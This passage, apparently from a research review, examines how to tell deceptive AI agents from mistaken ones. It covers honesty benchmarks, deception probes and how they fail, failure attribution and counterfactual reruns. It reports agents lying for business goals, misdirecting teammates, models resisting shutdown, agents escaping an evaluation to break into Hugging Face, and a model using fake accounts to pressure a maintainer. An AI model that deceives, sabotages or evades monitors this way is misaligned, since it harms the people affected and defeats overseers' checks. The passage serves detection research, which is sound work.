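A teammate rarely has access to any of these. It usually sees only the message, and wording alone may reveal very little. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a given statement in German or English. They counted an argument as deceptive if the writer did not believe the statement, whether or not it was true. Supposed signs of lying, such as vague wording and fewer first-person pronouns, barely correlated with deception. Classifiers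 that did well on older deception datasets performed near chance on these arguments, and language models labelled most of them honest.

### Asking without the incentive

A *knowledge check* is a neutral question, asked when the agent has no incentive to deceive, that shows whether it can state the truth. Whoever runs the team can open a fresh session with the same model, give it only the log, and ask whether any test failed. This works better than having the coding agent ask the testing agent what was in the log, because an agent that is hiding failures has the same reason to hide them again.

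The answers affect how strongly a false report counts as evidence of deception. In the earlier example, an honest testing agent made false reports on 10% of tasks and a deceptive one on 40%, so a false report had a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose 100 fresh copies read this log and one misreads it. If misreading is the only honest explanation, an honest agent would get this report wrong about 1% of the time. Compared with the deceptive agent's 40%, that gives a ratio of 40, and the probability of deception after one false report is 29% instead of 4%. If 40 of the copies misread the log, the ratio is 1, and the false report is not evidence of deception.

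Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used such questions to separate honesty from accuracy. Each of their 1,500 examples puts a model under pressure to say something false, for instance in a press statement. They also ask the model about the same fact three times without the pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Comparing the model's statement with these neutral answers measures its honesty, and comparing the neutral answers with the truth measures its accuracy. Applied to a testing agent that reports "all tests pass", the rules give these verdicts:

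| What happened | Answers to neutral questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests failed | "Two failed" | Lie, although the agent's belief is accurate |
| Two tests failed | "All passed" | Honest but inaccurate |
| Two tests failed | Inconsistent | No belief, so no lie |
| All tests passed | "Two failed" | Lie, although the report is true |

The last row is the case of Sartre's prisoner. The third row matters more in practice, because an agent that guesses may have no stable belief to contradict. Three matching answers are a fairly weak test of belief, because a model that misread the log one time in five would still read it correctly three times in a row about half the time. Ren and colleagues also chose situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody, but did not check separately for an intention to mislead.

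Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before, and reported that none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A test that only counted false statements could therefore make a more knowledgeable model look more honest. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to step out of its role and say whether it had told the truth, its answers matched their verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

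### Service agents that know what a customer is due

MASK examines single statements. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) extends the idea to agents that use tools and talk to a simulated customer. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 cases from eight services, including airline refunds, security deposits and debt collection. In 64 cases a written rule entitles the customer to what they want, and in the other 48 the agent should refuse.

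Before each conversation, the researchers give the model the policy and the customer's record and ask whether the customer is entitled to the remedy. At this point the model has no customer to deal with and no business goal. The researchers score the conversation for deception only if the customer is entitled and the model answered correctly.

The conversation then uses one of three sets of instructions. In the main condition, the agent has a private business goal that favours refusing, but nobody tells it to lie. In the second, it has instructions to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. In the third, the agent has no conflicting goal, which provides a baseline for how often it makes false claims. A judge model counts a lie only if it can quote the false claim from the transcript.

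With the incentive alone, the 18 models lied in about 24% of scored conversations on average. Explicit instructions raised the average to about 69%. The models differed enormously, as these results with an initially distrustful customer show:

| Model | Incentive only | Instructed to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
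| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 26% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 54% with a trusting customer, the highest rate for any model without an instruction to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied readily when told to but seldom otherwise, so a test that only instructed models to lie would have made the two look alike.

The customer could look up the policy and the record at any time, but the researchers made it less likely to do so when it was more trusting. For the 11 models that lied most, raising the customer's initial trust from low to high reduced the share of lies it detected from 72% to 32% and increased the share that succeeded from 18% to 58%. Higher trust reduced detection because of this design, and the size of the effect depends on how often the simulated customer checks. A real coding agent might behave differently, but it could also catch many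 false reports by looking at the test log, without knowing whether the testing agent had lied.

These models lied in about 38% of conversations whether the customer started out trusting or suspicious. An agent that lied tactically might lie more to a customer that seemed unlikely to check. The steady rate is weak evidence of a learned habit of siding with the company, but the agents may not have been able to tell how trusting the customer was.

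### When an agent has the fact but does not use it

A model that states a fact correctly during the check may still fail to use it in another setting. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting confident errors by whether any equivalent wording of the question gets the right answer. If one does, the model could have answered correctly but still got the original question wrong, with no motive to mislead anyone.

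Besides adding an incentive, a KnownLieBench conversation differs from its knowledge check in that it can last ten turns and gives the agent tools for reading the policy and the record. During the conversation, the agent might overlook a line that it read correctly in the check, which asked about nothing else. The condition without a conflicting goal gives an estimate of how often this happens. The check covers only whether the customer is entitled, so an invented fee or deadline could still be an honest mistake.

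An incentive might even cause an honest error. An agent told to limit refunds could read a vague policy too strictly and believe its reading. This is less likely in KnownLieBench, which uses cases with clear written rules, than in a coding team where two people could disagree about whether a flaky test counts as a failure.

A small pilot by the same researchers looked for the missing knowledge inside two models just before they answered. The researchers translated each model's internal activity into the words it was inclined to produce, and measured how far "yes, entitled" outweighed "no". When the customer asked the question, this margin was similar whether or not the model had been told to deceive, but at the moment of deciding it was lower in the models told to deceive. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, also distinguished entitled customers from others before it replied, so it had probably not lost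 the fact. But the pilot used only 16 short scenarios with explicit instructions to lie, and the researchers warn against treating the signal as a belief.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the testing agent wrote "two tests failed, but a clean report will close the task", a reader would see what it knew and why it lied. If it wrote "the log shows 'completed', so everything passed", a misread log would be the better explanation. The developer can usually read this text, and the team's operator can if the provider supplies it. Ren and colleagues did not rely on this text because it may be censored or unavailable.

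In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested how well one model could detect another's lies by reading its reasoning. They trained models to hold a secret, such as a fixed belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. GPT-5.5 Pro read the reasoning and the reply, then rated its confidence that the model was lying. It achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing would score 0.5. But to verify that the models held their secret beliefs, Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the belief, so the test favoured a judge that reads reasoning.

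Smith and colleagues accept an explicit statement of deceptive intent as good evidence of deception, but they object to treating its absence as evidence of honesty, because written reasoning does not always reflect what determined the answer. If researchers label every case without such a statement honest, a detector that only recognises talk of deceiving will get a perfect score. Future models may also need less written reasoning to plan a deception, learn to encode it, or reason without words. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, add that several developers have accidentally put training pressure on their models' written reasoning.

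Even complete reasoning can be ambiguous, since some agents notice a problem and then argue themselves out of it.

### How a deception probe works

While a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, its activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe's score is

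*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

Researchers collect activations from examples labelled honest or deceptive, and a program adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. They then set a threshold, often so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary replies, and test the probe on a different kind of deception. This method needs access to the model's internal activations, so developers and teams that run models with downloadable weights can use it, but the agent's teammates cannot.

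In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple facts that a model stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more elaborate deceptions, including a trading bot that hides an illegal tip from its manager. The probes' AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2%.

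That is still a likelihood ratio of about 73. If 1 reply in 100 were deceptive, a flagged reply would have about a 43% chance of being deceptive. But Cooney and colleagues set their threshold on ordinary replies to everyday requests. An honest agent reporting on a failed job under a deadline might set off the probe more often.

The probe may also have learned something other than deception. If the honest and deceptive examples have different instructions, it can succeed by detecting that difference. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. When true answers came from a normal assistant and false ones from a character, one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes had an AUC of 0.86. When both kinds of answer followed the same character's instructions, the AUC fell to 0.44,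 slightly worse than guessing.

Obedience distorted the probes' scores even more. In one test, a model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The wrong answer followed this rule and the right one used round brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful. Such probes might flag a testing agent as dishonest because it reported a failure in the wrong format. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that obedient answers were not always true. It scored perfectly on this test and 0.98 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

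*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a related problem. If a probe learns only from situations where the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer always matches the expected one, so the examples cannot show which one the probe is tracking. The choice of instructions has a large effect in general, accounting for 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

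### Why reliable labels are scarce

Smith and colleagues argue that these problems have a more fundamental cause than poor training data. To test whether a detector recognises strategic deception, researchers need examples they can label confidently, but they can seldom be sure what a model believed or intended.

Some deception may be only a conditioned reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice isn't necessarily trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector could catch every such reflex and miss a planned lie, or the other way round.

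Role-play is a second difficulty, which Smith and colleagues find in MASK. One example casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a breach has occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher. In another experiment, a user said that a correct answer to a virology question would help build a weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter but was hardly trying to deceive the user, since it then explained that it was trying to obstruct them.

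A prompt can also change what a model believes, as when Gemini seemed to accept that it was Qwen. If researchers establish a belief in one conversation and find a contradictory statement in another, both answers may be honest. This objection applies equally to knowledge checks and probes.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find all of them useful but insufficient:

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
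|---|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Known falsehoods are easier to produce and cover more cases | Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs still make labels doubtful |
| Take labels from written reasoning | An explicit plan to deceive is clear evidence | Silent deception gets the label "honest" |
| Train a known belief into a model | Researchers know what they tried to teach | They still have to find out whether the model believes it |
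| Study deception in real use | Actions can reveal beliefs that words conceal | Real incidents have more possible explanations |
| Hope that simple cases generalise | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception |

### Testing the workarounds

Cooney and colleagues offer the most careful version of the third workaround. They trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or habits, and checked that some of these beliefs affected the models' behavior on tasks outside the training examples. For example, a model that secretly believed the user was female should choose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. On such tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on their trained belief about gender in 78% of cases on average. Because the training had not covered these tasks, the behavior is less likely to be a mere reflex.

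The detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had simply received instructions to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy:

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, they must detect the lie somewhere, so they can only test detectors on lies that somebody can already find.

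Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the first workaround. They set intent aside and looked for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes are false. They trained larger probes, some of which read many layers and words at once, on about 153,000 conversations. They also used follow-up questions, as Smith and colleagues had suggested. After each step of an agent's work, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. They then supplied the answers "yes" and "no" in turn and compared the probe's scores. This can also expose misdirection, because an agent that misled someone using only true statements would have to deny having done so.

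In one test, agents did ordinary work while following secret instructions to sabotage it or pursue some other hidden task. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gap was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where, for the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

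They also used seven of the kinds of model that Cooney and colleagues had trained, and added one of their own. Each model denied having two hidden goals, only one of which it had. On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.997. The probes could not have relied on the text alone, because the same denial is a lie from one model and honest from another. But they were not clearly better than a simpler method. Measuring how strongly each model leaned towards admitting that it had been untruthful gave a median AUC of 0.91, the same as the main probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues had also kept only the lies that a reader of the model's reasoning could recognise, which removed the most doubtful cases.

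### False statements that a model may believe

The labels in Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data are not ideal for separating lies from errors, because they are based on the assumption that a model believes a fact if its conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output. A testing agent that had misread a log listing two failures would therefore be labeled as knowing about them. The assumption is reasonable for a capable model and a short log, but it presupposes an answer to the coding agent's question, which is whether the testing agent knew about the failures.

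Their own trained model provides a better test. When business customers ask about renting computer chips, it steers them towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It behaves normally with customers on the free plan. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers. When free-plan customers asked about the steering, the model gave the same false denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of these, no higher than its rate for true denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free-plan" character believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly distinguished a lie from an honest falsehood.

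The goal may also have been inactive, leaving little for the probe to find. A model trained to do badly at mathematics showed a similar pattern. The probe barely detected its denials (AUC 0.63) until the conversation included an example of the model doing badly, which raised the AUC to 0.93. This suggests that an agent may not know about its own habits until something reminds it of them.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that hides its hostility with one that sincerely believes its hostile behaviour is right. Deception probes classified the first as deceptive, but in some layers the second scored close to an ordinary honest model. This is the right result for a team that wants to know whether an agent lied, but it also means that an agent can pass a deception probe and still do serious harm.

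Ordinary mistakes may look honest too. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), some confident errors arise from nearly the same internal process as correct answers, because the model is recalling real associations that mislead it. Errors detached from the input look different inside the model, so a deception probe might mistake them for lies.

None of these experiments included a testing agent that had misread its log. A direct test would compare identical false reports from agents that misread a log, received a false log, guessed, or hid the failures. If a probe flagged only the agents that hid failures, the coding agent could use it to tell whether a false report was deceptive, at least until developers began training agents against the probe.

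### Probes in a team

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, used activations to monitor teams of agents, but they looked for abnormality instead of lies. Their system, AcMAS, averages the activations from normal runs to get a typical pattern. About 50 runs were enough to establish it. Each time an agent finishes a message, AcMAS measures how much the direction of the agent's activations differs from that pattern and flags the agent if the difference exceeds a threshold.

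Across five kinds of attack, AcMAS caught between 92% and 95% of compromised agents and raised false alarms on 4% to 7% of the others. But the compromised agents included some whose memories the experimenters had filled with false information. An agent that repeats such information in good faith is making an honest error, yet AcMAS treats it like a saboteur. AcMAS also performed worse at first on unfamiliar tasks, so an honest agent with an unusual job might look suspicious until the system had processed more examples of normal behavior.

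AcMAS needs access to every agent's activations, which commercial providers seldom allow. *AgentDecept* (2026) avoids this by feeding transcripts of Gemini agents to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probing that model's activations. The probe separated falsified work from other work with an AUC of 0.979. But with the threshold set to flag 2% of innocent turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsified work, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. False alarms also become more likely as an honest run gets longer. At the 2% setting, an honest run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

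A coding team could use this method without help from the provider. But the second model sees only the transcript, so its activations can reflect what a reader would infer from the text rather than what the original agent knew. If the testing agent misread the log, the second model may read it correctly and react to the false report as though it were a lie.

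## Investigating an incident and rerunning it

When a false report has let a faulty change through, the team usually still has a record of what each agent read, wrote and did. It can also run the same job again, which investigators can seldom do when they suspect a person of lying. The team first finds the agent and the action that caused the failure, then lists the innocent and deceptive explanations for that action. It then repeats the episode with one thing changed at a time, which is called a *counterfactual rerun*. If the testing agent stops reporting false passes once it gets the same credit for reporting failures, the difference in credit was probably the cause.

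### Finding the step that caused the failure

The mistake behind a failure may come long before anything looks wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking in step 12, another overlooked a film in it in step 16, and the team gave the wrong total in step 19. The agent that overlooked the film had the right information, like a testing agent that misreads a log.

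Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest if there are several. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 records of failed jobs from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours deciding which agent and step to blame, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases they labelled. The experts judged what a correction would have changed but didn't rerun the jobs to check.

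Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same work. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step 14.2%. Deng and colleagues raised these figures to 72.3% and 52.7% by first mapping which steps used information from earlier ones. These appear to be the best results on the whole benchmark. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, located the step more accurately than ten other methods, but did not compare their method with DeFA. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, add a check they call counterfactual verification, but it relies only on a model's judgment of what a repair would have changed.

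Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) located the right step in 90.9% of failures with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of a set of natural failures. The planted errors came from Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed, so the cause is known (*ReCast*, 2026). The natural failures were also longer, with about 27 steps to choose from instead of 6, so the gap does not come only from how the errors arose.

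Even the best automatic method would thus blame the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the Who&When failures. When it names the right agent, it does not explain why the agent acted as it did. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted failures into 14 kinds after studying more than 150 failed jobs. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises these kinds in three groups: specification problems, such as an agent departing from its role; problems between agents, such as withholding important information; and verification problems, such as skipping a necessary check. A testing agent leaves the coding agent without important information whether it overlooks two failures or hides them.

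Kong and colleagues produced 9,533 failed runs by interfering with successful ones, and the resulting data mix deliberate and accidental faults. In some runs, a program altered an agent's input to make it misbehave, and in others it replaced the agent's output with a faulty one. An agent that obeys an inserted order to withhold information is sabotaging the team, but an agent whose output was replaced has done nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues kept these two conditions separate, but the labels in Aegis record only the agent and the kind of error. A model trained on those labels could learn to find the fault but not to tell whether it was deliberate.

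### One change for each explanation

Suppose the team has traced the faulty change to the report that all tests passed. For each possible explanation of that report, the team can choose a change that should reduce false reports if that explanation is right and make little difference otherwise:

| Change in the rerun | Explanation under which false reports should become rarer |
|---|---|
| End the log with a plain count of failures | The agent misread the log |
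| Run the tests automatically and give the agent the log | The agent guessed to avoid the work |
| Repair the test tool | The agent relayed false output |
| Give full credit for reporting failures | The agent hid the failures for credit |

Some changes, such as telling an agent that somebody will check the report, are poor tests because they can affect honest and deceptive agents alike. Casey and colleagues' announcement that one player was informed had a similar drawback, because it changed both that player's incentives and the credibility of that player's warning.

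*CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents, which applies the same method to failed conversations. Where possible, the system replays the conversation while varying the model, its written instructions and its tools independently. It does not attribute a failure to a change in the instructions just because the failure came after the change. If the replays cannot isolate a cause, the system leaves the case labeled "unknown". Without that option, a team that had to choose between "mistaken" and "deceptive" would be tempted to guess.

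### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions

A well-known rerun concerns models that seemed to resist being shut down. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had given models a series of mathematics problems and then warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working, although they had been instructed to allow it. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

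In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined whether the instructions had caused the models to resist shutdown. The models had been told to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its task. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, even over unfinished work, Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

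A model with a strong drive for self-preservation should still have resisted shutdown at least some of the time when the order was clearer, so confusion over the instructions is the better explanation. The result is weaker evidence against a slight preference for staying on, because a clear order might override it. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of investigation to decide whether an apparently deceptive act has a simple cause.

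A testing agent could face a similar conflict if it is told both to "report the results accurately" and to "submit the report only when all tests pass". A false report might then be a bad attempt to obey both instructions. Before looking for a hidden motive, the team should tell the agent which instruction takes priority and rerun the job.

### A reason that the agents could not give

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes an office scenario in which nobody tells an agent to deceive. Four employees of a simulated company each let a personal agent decide whether they will work on rolling out a new search ranking or reviewing the company's system for running experiments. Bob can only do the rollout and Dan can only do the review. Alice and Carol, the two data scientists, have to take different tasks.

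Alice's and Carol's agents learn from private messages that both women want to avoid Bob because he has repeatedly harassed them. The agents' instructions forbid them to reveal anything an employee shared in private. Dan's agent, which runs the discussion, keeps asking anyone who refuses a task what the actual obstacle is. So an agent that wants the review can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give up and take the rollout.

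The private messages also make some false statements easy to recognise. Each woman has written that she has experience with rollouts and is seriously unprepared for the review. If her agent has read this and then says she is well suited to the review, it contradicts evidence it had. Taraz and colleagues count such statements as false claims. They count it as misdirection if an agent says only true things but gives something other than Bob as the reason. They do not claim that either category proves intent to deceive.

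They ran the scenario 10 times with each of seven models with downloadable weights, which gave 140 agents for Alice and Carol:

| What the agent did | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Sought the review and made a false claim | 41 |
| Sought the review and used only misdirection | 66 |
| Sought the review without deceiving | 28 |
| Sought the rollout because it suited the employee better | 5 |

Only 8 of the 41 agents that made false claims invented an event or a record. Most of the others exaggerated what real past work showed. The agents also seldom achieved their goals. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, and the rest usually failed because neither data scientist's agent would give way. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could not read, Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20.

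Taraz and colleagues then changed parts of the scenario. The percentages below are shares of Alice's and Carol's agents, before and after each change. The first two rows cover seven models and the others cover five.

| Change | False claims | Misdirection only | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction to keep confidences | 21% → 29% | 38% → 47% | 71% → 29% |
| Make that instruction stricter | 29% → 28% | 47% → 41% | 29% → 1% |
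| Stop pressing for reasons | 30% → 13% | 41% → 52% | 34% → 18% |
| Have Alice ask for the review outright | 30% → 32% | 41% → 40% | 34% → 32% |
| Add "Never lie" to the strict instruction | 30% → 28% | 34% → 38% | 2% → 3% |

An instruction meant to protect people's privacy made deception more common. Without the pressure to give reasons, agents made fewer than half as many false claims, but many switched to misdirection, so the total share that deceived fell only from 71% to 65%. A team that looked only for false claims would have greatly overestimated the improvement. All these rates come from one story, and Taraz and colleagues do not expect them to hold elsewhere.

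### An excuse that disappeared with the motive

In another version, Alice's agent had a convenient excuse. George, a colleague outside the project, asked whether Alice could help him for an hour at 4 p.m. Soon after, Bob proposed holding the first rollout meeting at the same time, his only free hour. Alice's agent could accept George's request and then say that Alice was busy.

In 28 of 70 runs, the agent gave George's meeting as a reason not to take the rollout and presented the time as fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in 8 of 10 runs and Qwen3.8-Flash in 1. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, "My 16:00–17:00 commitment cannot move".

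From the message alone, this could be an honest scheduling problem. The agent might have thought it rude to move a meeting it had just accepted, or might not have known that it could. To check, Taraz and colleagues removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob and left George's request, Bob's calendar and Alice's instructions unchanged. In 58 of 62 runs, Alice's agent now asked George to move the meeting or declined the 4 p.m. slot. In three of the other four, Alice and Bob moved the rollout meeting to the evening. In the fourth, Bob's agent confirmed the time too late and Alice's agent did not reply. Alice ended up working with Bob in every run.

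The models called the meeting immovable when Alice wanted to avoid Bob, but the same models were willing to move it when she did not, so they did not generally believe that accepted meetings cannot move. Their reasoning supports the same conclusion. In all 14 runs where a model with readable reasoning used the excuse, it identified Bob as the real reason, decided it could not say so, and chose the meeting as a substitute. In 8 of these runs, it noted that it had created the conflict, and in 13, it treated the same meeting as movable if that would help Alice get the review. Few studies have such good grounds for labelling individual cases as deceptive.

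The control also contained an honest error. A fault in the calendar tool sometimes showed Bob's agent an empty day, so it believed he was free and proposed a different time. Taraz and colleagues found the fault and excluded those runs. An investigator who saw only the messages might have wondered why Bob's agent was giving false information about his calendar.

Teammates can try a simple version of this test during the job by removing the obstacle an agent names. When Bob offered a later time, GPT-5.6 Sol still refused the rollout and wrote that scheduling was not the issue. Claude Opus 5 used the meeting as an excuse in four runs, and in all four it withdrew that reason but still refused. Similarly, if a testing agent blames a missing file for an incomplete report, the coding agent can supply the file and ask again. An honest agent may have a second obstacle, but an innocent explanation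 is less likely if the agent gives a new reason each time a teammate resolves the last one.

An agent's behaviour in one scenario did not predict its behaviour in the other. Every Kimi K3 agent deceived in the main scenario, but Kimi K3 used the ready-made excuse in only 2 of 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main scenario. Part of the difference in its behaviour between the two scenarios may come from the stricter confidentiality instruction in the excuse runs, since GPT-5.6 Sol often revealed the secret when the instruction was weaker.

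### Agents that argued themselves out of a doubt

Of the 41 agents that made false claims in the main scenario, 20 had recognised in their reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of those 20 argued the doubt away before posting. Carol's agent, for example, first reasoned that calling her strong for the review "would contradict her self-assessment". It then played down the contradiction, concluded that "it's not a lie", and told the team that she was "a real fit".

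In 12 of the 18 cases, the agent came to treat the false claim as true. In the other 6, it replaced the question with an easier one. For example, an agent might doubt whether Alice was prepared for the review, then note correctly that she had discussed related questions with Dan and post that as her reason for wanting the review. It never settled whether she was prepared. Of the agents that only misdirected, about half reasoned in one of these two ways.

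When an agent reaches a conclusion because it is useful, it is hard to decide what the agent believed when it posted. If its final conclusion was sincere, the claim was not a lie. A monitor that searched the reasoning for an open plan to deceive would miss most of these cases, and one that read only the last lines before the message would see only that the agent considered itself honest.

The instruction "Never lie on Alice's behalf" hardly changed the number of agents making false claims, but the number that did so without first recognising the falsehood rose from 9 to 16 out of 100. Taraz and colleagues suggest that the instruction made agents skip doubting the claim instead of acting on their doubt, but note that the effect is small.

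In one run, an agent may have first made an honest mistake, but it then knowingly left its team with a false belief. The agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, told the team that Alice had never done a staged rollout, although she had done two. In its next step, it described this as a factual error and considered correcting it, but decided not to because the truth would have weakened Alice's case for the review. It later admitted the falsehood only to Alice. Bob's agent repeated the claim to Bob in good faith.

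### What the other agents suspected

For an appendix to *Trilemma*, Taraz and colleagues had a language model read the complete records, including private reasoning, of 82 runs under the strict confidentiality instruction. The model found 187 cases, across 60 of the runs, in which an agent suspected or concluded that another was not being truthful. About half concerned misstatements of what people had said or agreed. Agents also distrusted reasons that were easy to work around, such as a clash that affected only one proposed meeting time.

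The agents raised 62% of these doubts openly. A misread message could have caused the same suspicion as a lie, and the model that counted the doubts had no information on whether they were justified. The figures therefore measure how often agents were suspicious, not how well they recognised deception.

Some agents also guessed the hidden motive. In at least 62 of the 82 runs, one data scientist's agent considered whether the other data scientist also wanted to avoid Bob. In one run, Carol's agent wrote, "Maybe Alice also doesn't want to work with Bob!" The agent was usually generalising from its own employee's secret.

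Bob's agent had no such secret, and in the main scenario it seldom thought of the explanation unless somebody hinted at it. In the 38 runs without a direct disclosure, it explicitly considered the possibility in 8 and had dismissed it by the end in 6 of those, sometimes after finding that Bob's past messages with both women were friendly. The two counts used different methods, and an agent can consider an idea without believing it. Still, they suggest that an agent can more easily guess a teammate's motive if it has the same one.

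### Two incidents in July 2026

In both incidents, outside investigators had to infer motives after agents had done something serious. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

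The two motives are hard to separate because either could lead an agent to break into the same place. To help separate them, a rerun could give the agents the scoring rules at the start. If they then left the platform alone, METR's explanation would become more likely. The 700 agents may also not have shared a single motive. Some may have wanted the scoring rules, while others may have simply joined an effort that their teammates presented as part of the job.

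The agents did respect some limits. Taraz and colleagues quote METR's report on agents that had already broken out of their test environment but refused to email a real person, because that was "likely unwanted contact or social engineering". Taraz and colleagues suggest that agents may apply different standards to computers and to people. So an agent that breaks one rule may not be willing to deceive its teammates.

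The second incident took place in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. One innocent explanation is that the model thought nobody real was involved. According to Taraz and colleagues, the institute's incident report describes agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they weren't.

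In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the attack rate did not fall. If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, this information should have made them rarer, provided the model accepted it. But a model that had explained away other evidence might have explained this away too. When the institute asked it a separate, neutral question, the model often said that attacking would be harmful, though this does not show that it used that knowledge during the task.

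Obedience is another possible explanation. Taraz and colleagues point out that the agents in both incidents already had an adversarial assignment, such as a cybersecurity test. To test whether the model thought the assignment required the attack, investigators would have to change the assignment. Telling the model that its target was real would not show this.

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The fake accounts support that description whatever the wider motive was, because a model that invents people cannot be honestly mistaken about whether they exist. It is less clear whether the model thought there was a real person to deceive, or whether it believed its task permitted the deception. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were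 being tested, so they may have become less willing to attack or better at recognising a test.

### Chance, recognised tests and untested motives

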